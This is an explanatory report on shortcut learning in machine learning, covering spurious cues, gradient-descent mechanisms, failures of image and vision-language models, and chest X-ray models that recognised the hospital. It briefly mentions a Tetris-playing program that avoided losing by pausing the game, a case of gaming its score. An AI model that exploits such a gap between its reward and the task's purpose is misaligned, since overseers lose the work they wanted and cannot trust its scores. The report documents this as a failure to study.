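# Shortcut learning, its commercial cost, and the pressure to build causal AI

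## What is shortcut learning, and why does training produce it?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. In the usual example, a model can learn to identify cows by the grass that appears in most photographs of them, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. An image classifier may also report grazing sheep in a picture of green hills with no animals. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues gathered such failures from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software, and argued that they are symptoms of a single problem.

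Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls but were smelling the paint. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Steinmann, Divo and colleagues describe the horse Clever Hans, which appeared to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. In both cases, the animals could pass the test without the ability the experimenters meant to measure.

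### Four levels of decision rule

A decision rule is any way of getting from an input to an answer, and every trained model implements one. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules by the tests they pass, using the example of a program that must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image has a white pixel. A smaller set contains the rules that get the training images right. Some of these fail on new images from the same source, which researchers call overfitting. A still smaller set also passes an in-distribution test, which uses held-out data drawn in the same way as the training data. The smallest set contains the intended solution, which keeps working under a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Shortcuts are the rules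 that pass the in-distribution test but fail after the shift.

To demonstrate such a rule, the researchers trained a small network on images in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new images with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes sat in other places, because it had learned location. Judging by shape would also have passed the first test, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training images favoured one of these three rules, but the network's design affected which one it learned. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in the image, could not have used the location shortcut.

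The intended rule depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues use a dataset of land birds and water birds, where water birds mostly appear in front of water. If the task is to identify the bird, the link between background and label is a spurious correlation, which means it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A model that classifies habitats should instead use the background and ignore the bird. Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish associations that exist in the world, like this one, from those created by careless data collection, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the water bird photos and none of the land bird photos.

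*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning in terms of probability. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the core part, the label depends on the spurious part under the training distribution but is independent of it under the deployment distribution, so the spurious part adds information only in training. This definition is precise but narrower than common usage. It excludes cues whose relationship to the label reverses in deployment, since they still carry information. It also excludes cases where the core part already determines the label but the model relies on the spurious part anyway. Researchers study both as shortcut learning, so it is more useful to define a shortcut loosely, as a decision rule that scores well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change.

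### Observing and intervening

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and on 80% of the days when a barometer's needle points low. Someone who sees the needle pointing low should expect an 80% chance of rain. Someone who pushes the needle down should still expect a 30% chance, because moving the needle does not change the weather. Statisticians write the first probability as P(rain | needle low) and the second as P(rain | do(needle low)). The notation do(X = x) marks an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside rather than observing its value.

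The two probabilities differ because air pressure affects both the needle and the rain. A common cause like this is called a confounder. If X acts on Y and nothing else connects them, as with a light switch and a lamp, the two probabilities are equal. In the cow photographs they differ, as they do for the barometer. P(cow | grass) is high, but pasting grass into a photograph does not make it more likely to contain a cow.

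Like confounders, causal chains can make a predictor unreliable. Steinmann and colleagues describe a chain in which A causes B and B causes C. A predicts C well until someone sets B from outside, after which A no longer predicts C.

A causal model describes how intervening to set one variable changes the probabilities of others. A correlational system relies on associations in observed data and does not represent these effects.

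### A worked example

For example, a program might have to sort photographs of cows and camels, in equal numbers, using two cues: the animal's shape and the background. The cues are independent given the label, so an odd-looking cow is no more likely than any other cow to stand on sand. Shape indicates the right animal 90% of the time, both in training and in use. Background does so 95% of the time in the training photographs but only 10% of the time in use, perhaps because the customer keeps cows in dry country and camels in a green park.

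The best possible decision rule weights each cue by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of how often the cue is right divided by how often it is wrong. Shape gets a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and background gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in the training data. When the cues conflict, the rule follows the one with the larger weight, so on the training data it always follows the background, which is right in about 68% of the conflicts.

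| | Training and in-distribution test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 85.5% | 9% |
| Only background right | 9.5% | 1% |
| Only shape right | 4.5% | 81% |
| Both cues wrong | 0.5% | 9% |

The background rule therefore scores 95% in testing but only 10% in use, while a rule based on shape alone scores 90% in both. A developer who chooses the model with the higher test score will ship the one that is less accurate in use.

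Two measures that researchers often report show the same reversal. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that scores photographs by background alone has an AUROC of 0.95 in testing and 0.10 in use. Regret is how far a policy's expected payoff falls short of the best achievable payoff. Even a rule designed with full knowledge of the reversal can get at most 90% of photographs right in use from these two cues. At one point per correct photograph, the background rule therefore has a regret of 80 points per hundred photographs.

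Relying on the background is the better policy where conditions hardly change. If a share q of the customer's photographs resemble the training data and the rest have reversed backgrounds, the background rule's accuracy is 0.95q + 0.10(1 − q), which exceeds 90% only when q is above about 94%. If the background is instead uninformative in the remaining photographs, so that the rule is right half the time, the threshold drops to about 89%.

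External validation means testing a finished model on data from a site, time or population that its builders did not use. It would have exposed the problem before the sale. Robustness means keeping performance under a stated set of distribution shifts. The shape rule, for example, is robust to any change of background but may not be robust to photographs taken from above.

### Why training favours the wrong cue

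The cow-and-camel program's training worked as it should. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average error on the training data, and the background rule has the lowest possible error on that data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, meaning that the best rule for the training data has to include the spurious cue, so two models trained the same way should fail the same way.

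That explanation is incomplete, because networks also rely on shortcuts when a better cue is available in the same data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs in order to use it. They built a dataset with one cue that needed a single piece and supported 95% accuracy, and many cues that needed six pieces and each supported 100% accuracy. Networks could learn the complex cues, and reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed. With the simple cue present, they reached only about 95%, and scrambling that cue lowered their accuracy to chance. The shortcut therefore lowered accuracy even on the in-distribution test, a worse result than in the cow example. However, simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules, is also a common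 explanation for why neural networks generalise as well as they do, so developers would not want to eliminate it.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures. In each image, they stacked a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

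A cue may be easy to pick up because it is simple or because it is large. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the paper's synthetic data, the core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time. When a second feature was correct 85% of the time but amplified 64-fold, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. In images, a ResNet-18 (a mid-sized convolutional network) relied too heavily on the colour of whichever object covered more pixels, even when that object indicated the label less reliably. Backgrounds cover many pixels, which may partly explain why models rely on grass to recognise cows.

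The two quantities are hard to separate outside such constructions. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label. A strong spurious correlation therefore makes a shortcut both more predictive and easier to learn.

### What gradient descent does with a dominant cue

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small parameter changes, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested gradient descent on a problem similar to the worked example but easier. One input, the shortcut, agreed with the label in 90% of training samples but only 10% of test samples. Another input always equalled the label, and the remaining 298 were noise. The researchers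 multiplied the shortcut by ten to imitate a prominent cue.

A linear model trained on 1,000 samples classified all of them correctly, but fewer than 40% of the test samples. Its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. One input always equalled the label, so a rule that used only that input would have scored 100% on both sets. The model instead used a shortcut that worked for some of the training samples and fitted the noise in the others.

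Many solutions can fit the training data perfectly, and shortcut learning depends on which one gradient descent approaches. When a linear rule can separate the classes completely, standard training moves toward the max-margin solution, the classifier that gets every training sample right by at least a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. A small weight on an amplified shortcut is enough to reach that margin on most samples, and in high dimensions a little weight on the noise corrects the exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that, with a strong enough shortcut, enough amplification and enough dimensions, the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. They also proved that a classifier with equal margins on all samples depends only on the perfect feature, provided there are more samples than dimensions. Since the data are the same in both cases,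 much of the reliance on the shortcut must come from the training objective.

This seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who found linear models nearly free of shortcut bias. The difference probably comes from the data. The max-margin argument applies only when the classes can be separated perfectly, as in the problem that Puli and colleagues built, but the classes overlap in the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues.

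Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, started from the cow-and-camel task and found two reasons why a model learns to rely on the background. The first is geometric. Fitting more samples by shape takes larger weights, so the model can keep its weights smaller by sorting the majority (cows on grass, camels on sand) by background and using shape for the few exceptions. The second is that the background's early influence fades slowly. At the start of training every sample has about the same influence, and the first steps push the background weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of samples in which background and label agree. With p at 0.95, that is nine tenths of the largest possible push. Later steps shrink as the errors shrink. Even where the final solution would ignore the background, its contribution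 relative to that of shape falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

To isolate this slow correction, researchers took a dataset in which a spurious cue agreed with the label half the time and duplicated the agreeing samples until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, networks trained on this set relied more on the cue than those trained on the balanced set.

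Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, named the general pattern: training reduces the loss using only some of the useful features and never discovers the rest. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, showed how this happens in a small nonlinear network. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so no straight boundary can separate the classes, while a third input agrees with the label in most samples. At first, the network's weights on the real pattern and on the shortcut both grow by a steady percentage, but the shortcut gets a far larger initial push. Soon the network classifies most samples with confidence, those samples contribute little to further updates, and growth on the real pattern stalls. They prove that accuracy is near 100% on samples that fit the shortcut and near zero on those that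 do not, after enough training to have learned the real pattern if the shortcut were absent.

The theorem holds only for extreme correlations, where the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with more exceptions, the network learned the real pattern but also kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. A modest number of counterexamples can therefore change what a network learns without removing the shortcut.

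*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) provides evidence that points the other way. It proves that full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, favours shortcuts, while the mini-batch version that developers normally use favours core features. This may be compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result for mini-batches, which seems to contradict it. Their theorem requires batches so large that little randomness remains, and it describes a fixed span of training, whereas the game-theoretic result concerns which features dominate in the long run. The safest reading is that gradient training often favours the dominant cue, and that batch size, training length and the strength of the correlation all affect how much. Nagarajan and colleagues concluded that no single mechanism explains the failures even in the simplest tasks, and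 later work has not overturned that.

### Many models, one test score

Some failures depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Their first example is a model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so many pairs of β and D fit them equally well. They showed two such pairs that matched the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure's starting point determined which pair it returned.

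The same thing happens in image recognition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would be more accurate on the pixelated ones.

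Underspecification explains the spread among the copies, which grew more than twentyfold, but not the average drop of 56 points, which all 50 copies shared to some degree. A developer who trained many copies and kept the best would recover a few of those points.

A small change to the worked example shows how underspecification differs from structural failure. If the background agrees with the label 90% of the time in training, the same as shape, then following shape and following background both score 90% on the in-distribution test, and no rule that combines them does better. In use, following shape still scores 90%, but following background scores 10%. Which one a customer gets would depend on the random seed or on the greater availability of the background.

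### Why more of the same data does not help

A larger sample from the same source gives a more exact estimate of how well each rule does on that source. In the original example, the background rule was already clearly ahead of the shape rule on a thousand test photographs, by about 95% to 90%. A million photographs would make that lead nearly certain. They would also include many more cows on sand, but these would still be about 5% of all the cows, so the log-odds would not change. Extra data cure overfitting because a memorised quirk fails on fresh samples, but a shortcut keeps working on fresh samples from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large datasets still contain many shortcut opportunities.

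If some of the training photographs come from the place where backgrounds are reversed, the background agrees with the label less often overall. Once those photographs make up about 6% of the total, agreement drops below 90%, and the best rule for the training data uses shape instead. A real network might need a good deal more than 6% because of the biases described above, but the calculation still shows that the source of the data matters much more than the amount.

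### Causal models, action and goals

People who propose "causal AI" as the remedy for shortcut learning often conflate three properties that can occur separately: having a causal model, being able to act, and having goals.

The epidemic equations in D'Amour and colleagues are a causal model. A health ministry could use them, with the right values for β and D, to estimate the effect of halving the transmission rate, but the equations themselves take no actions and have no goals.

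A system can act without any such model, and the ability to act evidently doesn't protect it from shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that was meant to play Tetris but avoided losing by pausing the game. They count this as a shortcut too, because the program exploited a gap between its score and the purpose of the exercise.

A system has goals if it selects actions to bring about an outcome and changes them when circumstances change. An intervention-capable system, which can predict the effects of possible actions and carry some of them out, could work without goals by carrying out the actions its user picks, one at a time. The distinction matters because the theoretical argument that robustness requires a causal model is about having the model, while most of the safety worries are about action and goals.

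Real systems mix correlational and causal learning. A shop's recommendation program may learn mostly from ordinary purchase records and partly from experiments in which the shop varied its prices at random. A language model learns word associations from text, and some of that text reports the results of controlled trials. Even an image classifier learns something from interventions when its developers rotate the training images or swap their backgrounds. Systems are therefore correlational to different degrees, and it is more useful to ask which interventions a given system can predict the effects of.

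The shape rule in the worked example is near the correlational end because it doesn't represent what would happen if someone moved the cow. It works in both places because the association it uses is the same in both. So a model can avoid one shortcut without being causal, although avoiding every shortcut under every possible shift might require a causal model.

### The argument under test

The claim that shortcut failures will drive the industry toward causal and acting systems has four links:

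1. Models that rely on shortcuts fail in deployment, and not only in tests that researchers design to break them.
2. Those failures cost the developers money.
3. Only causal models cure them.
4. The market will therefore push developers toward systems that model interventions and carry them out, despite the safety case for holding back.

Each step in the argument from shortcut learning to causal AI can fail independently. If most customers' data resemble the training data, shortcuts do little harm. When they do cause harm, hospitals, patients or users may bear the loss, and the developer may hardly notice. If adding a few thousand photographs from a second site fixes the model, nobody has to pay for a causal one. And a developer who does need a causal model might buy one that only predicts, and leave people to act on its predictions.

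## How have image classifiers failed outside their test sets?

Image classifiers supplied some of the earliest evidence for the argument's first link, that shortcuts cause failures in deployment. But accuracy can drop on new images for at least three reasons. A cue the model relied on may have stopped working, which is shortcut learning. The images may be harder, with smaller, darker or partly hidden objects, so that even a model without shortcuts would do worse. Or the people who labelled the new images may have drawn the boundaries between categories differently, in which case the model may be no worse than before. To isolate a shortcut, an experiment has to change the suspected cue while keeping the object, the image quality and the labels the same, which some of the best-known experiments do not do.

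### Animals at new camera locations

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or movement. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested whether a network trained to identify animals at some locations could identify them at others. They used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as coyote and bird. They trained the network on images taken on even days at ten locations, then tested it on images from odd days at those locations and on images from nine new locations.

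The network misidentified 19.06% of the animals at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. Biologists would otherwise have sorted these photographs by hand, so the network failed at a realistic task. Differences in region or species are unlikely to explain the gap, because all the cameras stood in one region with the same species, and the overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new locations. Labelling differences probably explain little, because experts sorted all the images into the same classes.

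It is harder to say how much of the extra error came from a shortcut. A shortcut was certainly available, because each camera had its own mix of species and a network that recognised the scene could guess the animal. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on images cropped to the animal, which removed most of the scene, the error rates fell to 8.14% at old locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap halved, from 22 percentage points to 11, which is consistent with the network having relied on the background. But cropping also made the animals larger and easier to identify everywhere, and the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at old ones. Lighting, camera angle and camera type also changed with the location, since some cameras used infrared and others a white flash.

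In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) attribute sharp drops in accuracy in new regions both to new backgrounds and to species missing from the training data. Failing to identify a missing species is not shortcut learning, because a network cannot name a species for which it has no label.

The 2018 paper also contains an early version of the cow example. ClarifAI, a commercial image-recognition service, labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels did not include "cow". These are too few photographs to estimate how often the service failed.

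### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background more cleanly. They grouped photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. Then they cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one version, the background came from another image of the same class, so a dog might appear against the background of another dog photograph. In the other, it came from an image of a randomly chosen class. Both versions contain the rough edges that pasting leaves, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network relies on the background to identify the class.

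The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

Both networks lose about 20 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, but the misleading background accounts for 6 points of the loss in the first network and 14 in the second. The rest comes from side effects of the editing. Comparing only the original and random-background rows would miss this difference in how much the networks rely on backgrounds. Across the ten networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, the misleading background accounted for 6 to 22 points of the loss.

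They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. The figure is relevant to deliberate attacks, but much less so to ordinary use, where nobody picks the background to fool the network.

### Averages that hide the worst group

Waterbirds, the dataset of land birds and water birds described earlier, also consists of cut-out objects on new backgrounds. Most of its images show birds against their usual background, but two small groups show water birds on land and land birds on water. Standard networks do well on average but much worse on these two groups. Pasting artefacts cannot explain the difference, since every image is a composite.

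Average accuracy hides this because it weights each group by its size. Suppose 95% of the test birds appear against their usual background, and a model names 98% of those correctly but only 60% of the others. Its average accuracy is 96.1%. If water birds on land made up 1% of the test set, the model could get every one of them wrong and lose only one percentage point. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

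Worst-group accuracy can reveal only shortcuts that somebody already suspects. To compute it for the bird images, researchers must first think of the background as a possible cue and label it in each image. A model that relies on some other cue could have good worst-group accuracy and still fail outside the test set.

### Texture, pose and surroundings

A shortcut can also involve the object itself. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and Michaelis describe tests on images that combine one object's shape with another's surface texture. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the texture of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 put 63.9% of its probability on "Indian elephant", 26.4% on "indri" (a kind of lemur), 9.6% on "black swan", and about 0.1% on all other classes combined, including every kind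 of cat.

People shown the same kind of repainted picture relied much more on shape, so the animals were still recognisable. When Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same network design on repainted images, it also learned to use shape, which suggests that the original training data had encouraged it to rely on texture. A texture rule may work well on ordinary photographs, where cats do not have elephant skin, but fail on drawings or silhouettes.

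ObjectNet, a dataset that Barbu and colleagues introduced in 2019, contains photographs of household objects in unusual poses and rooms. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did much worse on it than on ImageNet's own test images. It is a demanding test of robustness but a poor way to isolate a shortcut, because it changes several things at once. An overturned chair in a bathroom has an unfamiliar background, but it may also be harder to recognise from that angle, even for a person. Matching the objects to ImageNet's categories can also introduce labelling differences.

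### Did scale remove the problem?

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used networks much smaller than current ones. Scale may have solved the problem since then, depending partly on what developers scaled up. When Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of training data sixteenfold, using the same kind of images, accuracy rose with more data but the background gap hardly changed. This fits the earlier argument that more data from the same source does not remove a shortcut.

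Among networks trained on all of ImageNet, the background gap fell from 13.6 points for the least accurate network to 7.8 for the most accurate. The more accurate networks were also better at guessing the class from the background alone, so they still used the background but had become better at using the object when the two cues conflicted.

CLIP models were trained on much larger and more varied data, learning to match images with captions from the web. They can classify a photograph by selecting the best fit from several written labels. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP models were more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, which weigh image features to choose among fixed labels, and that larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones.

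However, the same analysis found more than 220 cases in which CLIP models failed, and only some of them involved spurious visual cues. Others involved ambiguous labels, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, or text inside the image that misled the models. CLIP did significantly worse than the linear classifiers on both kinds of case. Learning from captions evidently reduced one kind of error and added others, although the errors on ambiguous labels are due more to the labels than to the model's vision.

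The best-known evidence that CLIP relies on visual shortcuts comes from CounterAnimal, a 2024 dataset. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models are less accurate on the uncommon set. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a gap of more than five points for every CLIP model in the original study.

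Unlike the pasted images, CounterAnimal's two sets contain different photographs of different animals, so they may differ in more than background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tested this by masking out the surroundings before classification. For some models the gap barely changed, staying at around 10 points for one and 6 for another, so the background cannot fully explain it in those models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. CounterAnimal therefore shows that CLIP models have trouble with some unusual photographs, but it is weak evidence that they rely on backgrounds.

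### Five-legged animals

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have a related problem. They can recognise a familiar object and report what is usually true of it instead of what the picture shows. This fits the loose definition of a shortcut, because an object's identity predicts its number of legs almost perfectly unless someone has changed that number.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues edited pictures to give animals an extra leg, add a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and make similar changes to flags and game boards. Five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17.05% across the altered images and optical illusions, and 2.12% on animals with an extra leg. About three quarters of their answers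 matched what is normally true, such as the Adidas logo having three stripes.

Poor counting might also explain these failures. A model's perfect score on normal animals would not rule this out, since it could answer "four" without counting. But Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover the leg count with 95.26% accuracy from the output of the vision encoders, the components that turn images into numbers for the language model. For animal legs, at least, most of the necessary information was available and the models did not use it.

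Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations more thoroughly in *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of images that differ in the number of one part, such as a rabbit's ears, and kept most of the numbers small. People scored almost as well on the altered images (97.5%) as on the normal ones (98.9%), but the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number, whereas poor counting alone would have produced a wider spread of wrong answers. The models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the images with a part removed, but for at most 36% of those with parts added.

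Larger models did better in most of the open-weight families in this study, although Vo and colleagues had found the opposite in two older families. But size did not guarantee accuracy on altered images. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy on normal images, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, while the much smaller open-weight Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Turning it on in four open-weight models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average. Warning the models that some images were digitally altered helped about as much.

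*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that showing a model the original image alongside the altered one often improves its answers, especially when the change is easy to compare, but does not consistently stop it from giving the usual answer.

### Models from late 2026

Newer models do better on some of these tests. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on Vo and colleagues' benchmark. The best model in the 2025 study scored 20.25% on its counting questions and 29.61% on its yes-or-no questions, so the improvement is large even if the two studies weighted the questions differently.

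Lan and colleagues also built a new set of 400 test cases, on which six models scored between 17.8% and 31.3%. The scores are low partly because the researchers discarded the candidate questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly, and because in half the cases a model got credit only if it answered four related questions correctly. The results show that it is still easy to find images on which several leading models fail, but not how often the models fail on images that weren't selected for difficulty.

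The most recent study, *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026), tested models on pictures with one object out of place, such as an eagle instead of a parrot on a pirate's shoulder. It kept only the pictures for which a model gave the expected answer without seeing the image. The table shows how often three models named the object in the picture when they saw it, as a share of replies that named either that object or the expected one.

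| Model, tested in November 2026 | Clear image | Heavily blurred image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1% | 90.8% |

Eleven open models scored between 64% and 82% on clear images. The three newer models still rely on shortcuts, but this affects at most one clear image in ten. They may still miscount the legs of a five-legged dog, since naming a whole object is probably easier than counting its parts. The images have also been public since 2023, so some may have been in the models' training data.

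When blur makes a picture harder to read, the models more often take the shortcut of answering with what is usual. Vankadaru and DuTell blurred entire pictures and then restored only the out-of-place object. This raised the share of answers that matched the image by 10 to 35 percentage points in the nine open models they tested this way. Restoring an equally large area elsewhere made little difference.

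Few customers will photograph a five-legged dog, but the failure matters more in work that involves looking for unusual cases, such as checking a road for obstacles or a scan for disease. Tests on edited pictures cannot measure how often it occurs in such work.

### When context helps

Context can be a useful cue. Xiao and colleagues found that their standard networks needed the background to classify about 35% of test images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also recognise objects faster in expected settings, but depend on the setting much less than networks do.

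The effect of removing context varies with the task. Vo and colleagues more than doubled accuracy, to 38.14%, by removing the backgrounds from their altered images. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted and gained only 4.3 points. When Vankadaru and DuTell cropped pictures to the out-of-place object, eight of nine open models named it less often, even though the rest of the picture had suggested the wrong answer. The surroundings presumably helped the models identify the object as well as misleading them. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) offers a way to measure the object's own contribution by placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random noise, where no scene can help or mislead the model.

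A context cue, such as the background in the cow-and-camel example, does little harm where conditions hardly change. A wildlife reserve that never moves its cameras can expect an error rate close to the 19% in the camera-trap study, as long as the animals and vegetation stay much the same. Recognising the scene may even help the network there. The reserve would have little reason to pay for a model that also works elsewhere unless it planned to put cameras there.

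## What happened when hospitals used such models?

Hospitals test the argument's first link better than photographs of animals do, because they run prediction models on real patients and researchers can later compare the predictions with what happened. However, the clearest medical examples of shortcuts come from X-ray models that researchers trained for study. The best-documented failure of a product in use is that of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted, but it is harder to tell how much of that failure came from a shortcut.

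### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a convolutional network trained on chest X-rays from two institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, Indiana University's hospital network.

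The two training hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia labels. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried one, against 1.2% of the NIH images, partly because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and partly because the researchers labelled its images more liberally. Ranking images by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, predicted the pneumonia labels with an AUROC of 0.861. A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

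When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on one hospital at a time, so that recognising the hospital no longer helped, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, so it was apparently no worse at finding pneumonia there than at the hospitals it was trained on. The score of 0.931, from the test that mixed the two hospitals, had overstated its ability.

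To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
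| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the researchers widened the gap in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, scores rose on images from familiar sources and fell on images from Indiana. This is direct evidence of a shortcut, like the swapped backgrounds in the ImageNet experiments, because the researchers changed the suspected cue while holding the overall pneumonia rate constant. The Indiana scores are imprecise, though, because only 39 images from there showed pneumonia.

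COVID-19 detectors had an even easier shortcut. Several teams had trained them on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so the detectors could use any consistent difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images from those sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

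The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predictions moved towards the class in which each marker was more common, and further than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. They also tested two other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the network's complexity did not cause it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

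DeGrave and colleagues warn that external validation can make a model look better than it is. In the Spanish data too, positive and negative images differed in some irrelevant ways, such as how technicians had positioned the patient. A model that relies on such a cue will keep part of its score at the new hospital.

Radiology algorithms commonly perform worse at new hospitals, but the drop is often small. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms and found that 70 performed worse on outside data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by 0.05 or more for 42 algorithms and by 0.10 or more for 21. These counts include drops from every cause, so they are an upper limit on how many algorithms had large drops because of shortcuts. More may have relied on shortcuts without a large drop.

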